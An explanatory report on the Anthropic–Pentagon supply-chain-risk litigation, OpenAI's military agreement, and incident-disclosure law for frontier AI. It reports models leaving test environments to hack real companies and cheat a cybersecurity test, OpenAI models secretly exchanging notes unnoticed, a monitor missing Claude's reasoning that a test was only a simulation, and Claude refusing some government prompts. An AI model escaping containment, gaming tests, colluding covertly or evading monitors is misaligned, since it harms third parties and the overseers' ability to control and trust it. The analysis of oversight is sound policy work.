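US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of their dealings with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a special version, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in place when the department gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

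In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

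Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account the government does not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

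At 3.47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk and announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael wrote a four-page memo of reasons dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

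### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. OpenAI names three red lines for this work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's prohibitions. But the contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the language Anthropic had rejected.

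According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company also keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards it builds into and around a model. It runs the model through the cloud, keeps its own security-cleared staff "in the loop", and has further contractual protections. OpenAI argues that this approach is safer than relying mainly on a usage policy, as it says other laboratories have done.

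In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He wrote it hours after his company had lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI's arrangement may give the supplier more practical control than Anthropic had, because a filter can block a request that a contract clause can only prohibit. If OpenAI really has full discretion over its safeguards, it can block even a lawful request from the department, which is much the same veto that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic.

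### What each side could not see

The Pentagon could not inspect Claude's inner workings. At a hearing in July, government lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The department did test each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitated the department's real tasks. Such tests can only reveal faults that the prompts happen to trigger, but the government gave Judge Lin no evidence that the tests were inadequate.

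The department also misunderstood facts that Anthropic could easily have explained. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut down that model, and the model does not change by itself. The government eventually stopped defending the claim. Anthropic could not correct it earlier because it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing.

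Anthropic could see very little of what the military did with Claude. It could not read the department's prompts or see the risk score that Claude Gov gave each one. It also had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. In Becker's terms, the chance that Anthropic would detect a breach was close to zero, so the prohibitions depended almost entirely on the department's good faith.

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a small news site's account of the appeal ruling, describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation abroad raised "material doubts" about whether the company might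 make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use in question. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else.

Anthropic had few ways to learn how the military was using its model. One was to ask a contractor, and the department treated the question as a sign of hostility. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask, which would make Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition harder to meet. Anthropic knew most about how Claude fails, while the department was responsible for the operations, so nobody could meet both parts of the condition unless the company and the department talked to each other.

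### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of them. The case before Lin covered Hegseth's use of section 3252 of the military's procurement law, his ban on commercial dealings, and Trump's order to all agencies. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

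Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms for months and offered to help the department move to another vendor. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

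She also found that the department had skipped most of the checks in the law. The Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would do. Hegseth asserted this, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one. The obvious alternative was to use the normal procurement rules to stop buying Claude. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Michael explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation. Following it would have given the assessment a modest degree of independence, because someone other than the negotiator would have made it.

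On free speech, Lin applied a test for government retaliation. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The evidence of motive was unusually direct. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the prohibitions for two years without calling them a security risk. The government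 had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the risk.

Lin set aside the section 3252 label and ruled that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out Trump's order. She noted that the government had conceded it had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

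### The D.C. Circuit and Judge Henderson's dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
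| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Outcome | Lin set the label aside | D.C. Circuit upheld the label |

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

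The judges also applied this reasoning to Anthropic's point that it has no remote switch. The military will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one before delivering it. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had considered one such case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the public health agency. She gave it little weight because Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

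Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the other terms in the list, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and therefore covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, it would not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She added that the broader reading would leave whichever company replaced Anthropic with this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

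Her reading fits the list better. The majority reads "manipulate" so broadly that it also covers sabotage and malicious functions, which makes those words nearly redundant. The majority reasonably replies that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 even though an existing law used "an adversary", so it presumably wanted broader coverage. Even so, every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A definition that covers all of them lets the Secretary choose whom to exclude and gives courts very little basis for deciding when that choice is wrong.

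### Why the courts disagreed

The different wording explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered a government-wide ban and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, while the D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain. A dispute over a contract term can plausibly explain why a department would drop a supplier, but not easily why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

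On free speech, though, the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, not because of its advocacy for AI regulation. The same three judges had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the decision in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael's memo partly supports both courts, because it lists both the refusal and the company's press statements as reasons the risk had grown.

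Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have seen the evidence and had a chance to answer before the label took effect. She relied partly on an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit itself had required this for Hesai, a firm that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the department needed to move quickly with Anthropic. It added that any mistake was harmless, because the company received the supporting material on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth still denied reconsideration on 3 June. But Hegseth was reconsidering his own decision, which he had publicly called "final" in February.

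Judicial deference widened all these differences. A court normally asks whether an agency considered the relevant facts and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. Judges give more weight to an agency's predictions about national security threats, because they know less about these threats than the agency does and a mistake could kill people. The D.C. Circuit invoked this principle. Lin accepted it too, but held that even maximum deference could not help a department with no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role".

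The war made judges even more cautious. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This comparison is a sensible way to decide who bears the risk of a temporary mistake, but it is a weaker reason to defer to the government months later, when the judges have the full record and time to read it.

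Claude's opacity helped the government's case. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the Dutch SyRI case, the state lost because it would not let anyone verify how its model worked. Anthropic, by contrast, had no such secret to disclose, since no developer can fully explain its own model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if unpredictability justifies excluding Anthropic, it would also justify excluding OpenAI. The remaining difference between the two companies is whether the Secretary trusts them, and a court that defers to him on that question has almost nothing left to review.

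On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by all the court's active judges. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. The full D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this one because of that record (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply.

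### The case for the department

Voters elect a president, the Senate confirms the Secretary of War, and Congress passes the laws that both must obey, but nobody elected Amodei. The authority to forbid a lawful military use belongs to those who make the law, and a company that disagrees can campaign to change it. The D.C. Circuit took this view when it wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the Secretary must balance the competing risks. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor selling the military something essential and then reserving control over lawful uses of it.

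Limits set by companies also create practical problems. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. A military with several AI suppliers would also have to follow several sets of private rules, and the phrase "mass surveillance" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about what each set covers.

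The "any lawful use" standard is weak because the government often decides for itself what is lawful. In classified operations, government lawyers normally interpret the law, and outsiders rarely see their reasoning. For autonomous weapons, one of the main limits is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. "Any lawful use" therefore partly means any use the department permits itself. The democratic argument for letting the government set the limits is strong if Congress and the courts can see enough to enforce the law. Otherwise, it mainly shows that the Secretary should be accountable to someone.

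### The case for the supplier

Anthropic's claim to expertise is strongest on autonomous weapons. Amodei told the department that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from a wish to second-guess military operations. The company believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An aircraft maker makes a similar judgment when it refuses to certify a wing for a certain load. The argument will stop applying once models improve enough, and joint tests on realistic tasks could show when Claude had reached that point.

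Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". It also raised a reliability concern, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Under existing law, an official may read one person's public posts and look up one person's property records. A model could do this for everyone in the country and combine the results, and Congress might never have considered whether to allow that. Technical knowledge helps a company see this problem early, but it gives the company no special right to decide how much surveillance a democracy should accept.

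Anthropic can answer that it was deciding only what it would sell. The department had other vendors, as Hegseth said, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from military systems. This answer is less convincing if only a few companies can build the best models and all of them refuse, because their terms of sale would then work like laws. Those terms are also private decisions. Anthropic alone decided that its model could assist offensive cyber operations, and it could drop its two prohibitions the same way.

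Both arguments are compatible with the department buying from someone else and Anthropic keeping its terms. The lawsuits arose because the government also penalized Anthropic, which expected the full set of measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A threat of that size affects other companies too, and can do so even if the government never repeats it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. In another brief, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about its risks. They are among the few people who know where the models fail, so overseers would lose information if they kept quiet.

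### Who oversees the department and its suppliers

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to notify the relevant committees and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation. The committees were legally entitled to it, but according to Lin, none asked for more. Lin declined to guess what Congress would have done if the department had briefed it properly. Congress still has more power than any other overseer, because it can cut off funding and could write either of Anthropic's prohibitions into law for every supplier.

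Committees depend heavily on what the department chooses to tell them about classified work. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate more directly, with staff who can audit programmes, demand documents and report to Congress. But the law allows the Secretary to stop an investigation on national security grounds, provided that Congress learns the reasons, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. Trump did so in January 2025, along with the inspectors general of more than a dozen other agencies. An official whom the president can remove is useful for finding waste or a badly tested model, but is in a much harder position when the president has personally ordered the conduct under review.

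Courts are the most independent of the three, since judges have tenure for life. They made the department give its reasons, and the claim about disabling Claude in mid-operation did not hold up under scrutiny. But a court considers only the dispute that somebody brings to it. Anthropic knew it had been harmed and could afford to sue. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it, and those who suspect it struggle to prove it. The litigation examined the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier in detail but hardly touched on its use of the model, and neither court had to decide what Claude did in Venezuela or whether anyone had used it to watch Americans.

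### OpenAI's programme for oversight bodies

In August 2026 OpenAI offered to help with this problem by supporting the public bodies that oversee national security work. It had already acknowledged, in principles introduced by *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power. Under the offer, set out in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI will provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products over the following year. It will also work with oversight bodies on trial versions of tools for examining the records of a model's inputs, its outputs and the other software it used in an AI-assisted decision.

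Such records would have helped in several of the disputes over military AI. After a strike like the one on Minab, a reviewer could check whether the model had received a current satellite image and whether it had flagged any uncertainty. OpenAI argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot keep up with systems that work at machine speed, which is plausible given how little time analysts had in Iran. Some of the design is careful, since the oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. OpenAI also says that it has no oversight role over the government and should not have one.

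The overseers would learn about military AI from a company that sells it to the military. This matters even if OpenAI acts in good faith. A training course tends to cover the failures that its teacher knows about and considers important. A tool shows the records that its designer thought to collect, and may miss, for instance, a change the supplier made to its safeguards the week before. Staff who have used free credits to learn one company's products may find it awkward to recommend that the government stop buying them. An inspector general's office that joined the programme could still conduct an independent review, but it would partly depend on a company whose products it may have to investigate.

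Refusing all help from suppliers would be a poor solution, because few people outside the companies understand these systems well. An oversight body could take training from several competing developers. Its own engineers, or university researchers, could test the tools with planted errors, including errors in OpenAI's models. The body could pay for this itself, since Congress could easily match the $5 million, which is a fortieth of the maximum value of Anthropic's 2025 contract.

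The programme's money and training would still not give anyone a new right to obtain the department's records, and OpenAI's tools can analyse only the records that the department keeps and hands over. Congress could create such a right by requiring the military to log every AI-assisted targeting or surveillance decision, whichever company's model it uses, and to give cleared reviewers access to the log without the Secretary's permission.

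## What AI companies must tell outsiders about incidents and unreleased models

Outsiders know so little about advanced AI partly because of military secrecy and partly because developers test their models in private, often for months. In 2026 some of those tests harmed other companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), one of the two was more powerful than any model OpenAI had released. The models had been secretly exchanging notes during May and June, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks.

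### Who found the other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reading old test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the 24th it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It notified those organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it used, on the 27th, and told the public on the 30th. It reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

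In that search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026), a longer assessment from September, explains that the company found it in August while assembling transcripts for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

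The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. On 28 July its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. AISI found no resulting harm. It notified the software platform GitHub, contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August.

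Meta and Google were less forthcoming. The Information ran the Meta story as an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective. Google's model, Gemini, hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google learned of this at the end of July and decided it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the public found out in September from the *Wall Street Journal*, whose account Google then confirmed.

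| | When it happened | Who noticed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April onwards | Anthropic, in July and August | Anthropic's own posts, 30 July and September |
| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July | AISI's own report, 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Press exclusive and Meta's confirmation, 5 August |
| Google | May | Apparently Irregular, which ran the test; Google heard at the end of July | Press report in September |

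Anthropic and AISI chose to publish, but Google did not. Nobody has shown that Google broke a law, and it could reasonably say that Anthropic's post had already warned the industry about tests like Irregular's, so another announcement would have made nobody safer. But customers and legislators would have wanted to know that Gemini had done the same thing.

The order of events shows how much depended on OpenAI speaking first. Anthropic investigated because OpenAI had published. Irregular began its own investigation after hearing from Anthropic, and Google heard about Gemini within days, probably not by coincidence. If OpenAI had made the same choice as Google, the other incidents might well have stayed hidden.

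### Models that outsiders have never heard of

The companies had not publicly released two of the models involved, OpenAI's more powerful model and a research model that Anthropic describes as roughly equal to Mythos 5. Outsiders know what these models did because the companies told them.

Once a company sells a model, customers complain about it, academics test it and rivals compare it with their own. None of this happens with a model that stays inside the company, and a regulator who has never heard of the model can't ask about it or notice that a report on it is missing. Companies may use their most capable models internally for months to write code and do research, sometimes without the safeguards they add for customers. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm can come from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public products.

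The developer may not know what its model has done either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that before July it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. When it later tried new software for spotting reckless behaviour in transcripts, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the test as a simulation in which nobody was being harmed. A rule that requires companies to report what they know will therefore miss some of the worst cases unless it also requires them to look for incidents.

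### A capability limit that companies would measure themselves

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

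To calculate it, one gives the model a text and records the probability that it assigned to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that actually came next. With n words and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number and tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more data.

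Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it much better at hacking or research without improving how well it predicts ordinary text. A company near the floor could therefore spend its money on reinforcement learning instead of better text prediction, making the model more capable without changing its score.

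Even with a better formula, a company that measures its own models could hide one that scores below the agreed floor. If the floor is 8 and an internal model scores 7.5, the company could report an older model's score or choose a text that the new model happens to predict badly. To catch this, an outsider would need access to the model's probabilities, a secret test text, and some assurance that the company had handed over its best model. That assurance is the hardest to get, because it requires a complete list of the company's models.

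Kaplan's openness was useful, but the figures still came from the company that the limit would restrain. Anthropic itself had called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way of pacing AI development. Forcing a company to reveal a model it would prefer to hide would take a law, because a voluntary agreement, such as the White House accord of September 2026, can't easily do it.

### California's SB 53

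California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes the heaviest duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes all the leading American companies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the state's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while making them disclose enough for public bodies to check. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and govern their internal use of models. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities and the results of their risk assessments.

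Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that concern a model before its release. But the company carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and OES has little to compare it with.

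Developers must also report every "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury follows.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows.
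- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's AI safety law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of a few ways listed in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), including a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight." So the legislature foresaw models that hack on their own, but the law treats the risk of such an attack as catastrophic only if it could cause harm on that scale.

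That is probably why California decided that OpenAI's incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the four categories apply only when someone has already been harmed. The fourth comes closest to covering models that secretly swap notes for weeks, and OpenAI's models arguably met it. But someone would have to judge that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the developer holds most of the evidence. By the same standard, the other companies probably had nothing to report either.

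A high threshold can help a state office avoid missing a serious report among thousands of trivial ones, since models misbehave in small ways in tests every day. Ziosi treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California still has to make. But a system in which most reports come only after deaths or injuries can't give much warning. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

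Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which contained the same requirement. Scott Wiener, who sponsored that bill and also wrote SB 53, told Pho that the veto had been a mistake.

The 15-day deadline also runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, so if the incident had met the threshold, the report would have been due in late August or September. A developer that monitors its tests poorly therefore gets more time to report.

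### What happens to a report

The public can't request incident reports or internal-use summaries, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but when doing so must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security (statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack). Even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, OES will publish a yearly report on the incidents reported to it.

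Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the size of the punishment and the chance of detection. Here the punishment is small, and the chance of detection isn't high, since the state would mostly learn of an unreported incident from an employee, a victim or a journalist. Bad publicity may worry companies more than the fine, but the confidentiality rules limit that publicity.

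In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, filed the first known complaint under the act. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards promised in the company's own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. This protects a company that has done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a complaint was weak or the office never looked into it.

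Few people understand the models well enough to check companies' claims. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring expertise to the state, but regulators will often be checking the claims of former colleagues.

### New York and attempts to override the states

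New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has much the same design as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to that law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

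New York's version, like California's, went through bargaining. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53 before it passed. New York's most useful addition may be a dedicated office, because California's Office of Emergency Services also has to deal with wildfires and earthquakes.

The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposal to bar them from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though a court or Congress could override one. California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi and co-authors published advice on implementing it.

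Supporters of a single federal law fairly point out that a company answering to 50 states may spend more time on paperwork than on safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied in February that Congress has a record of gridlock on AI and data protection, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). If Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, incident reporting becomes voluntary again for most of the industry. After the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules for tests of advanced models.

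### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model while it is still in training.

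Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 spells out these duties. Companies that sign it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

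A model's hack of an outside company could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, even if nobody died and the damage was less than a billion dollars. If a company did report one of the summer's incidents to the AI Office, the public might not know, because the Commission has to protect confidential business information.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties applied have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, bring in independent experts and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

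| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who oversees developers | OES and the attorney general | An office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | The AI Office |
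| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

These powers are much stronger than California's, but they leave a gap for internal models. The act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market. The code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development, but a company that builds a model in California, uses it only for its own research and never offers it in Europe has a good argument that the act doesn't apply. Withdrawing a model from sale also wouldn't stop its developer from using it.

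### Employees who report

Employees are often the only people outside management who know what an internal model can do. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report serious safety risks or breaches of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins.

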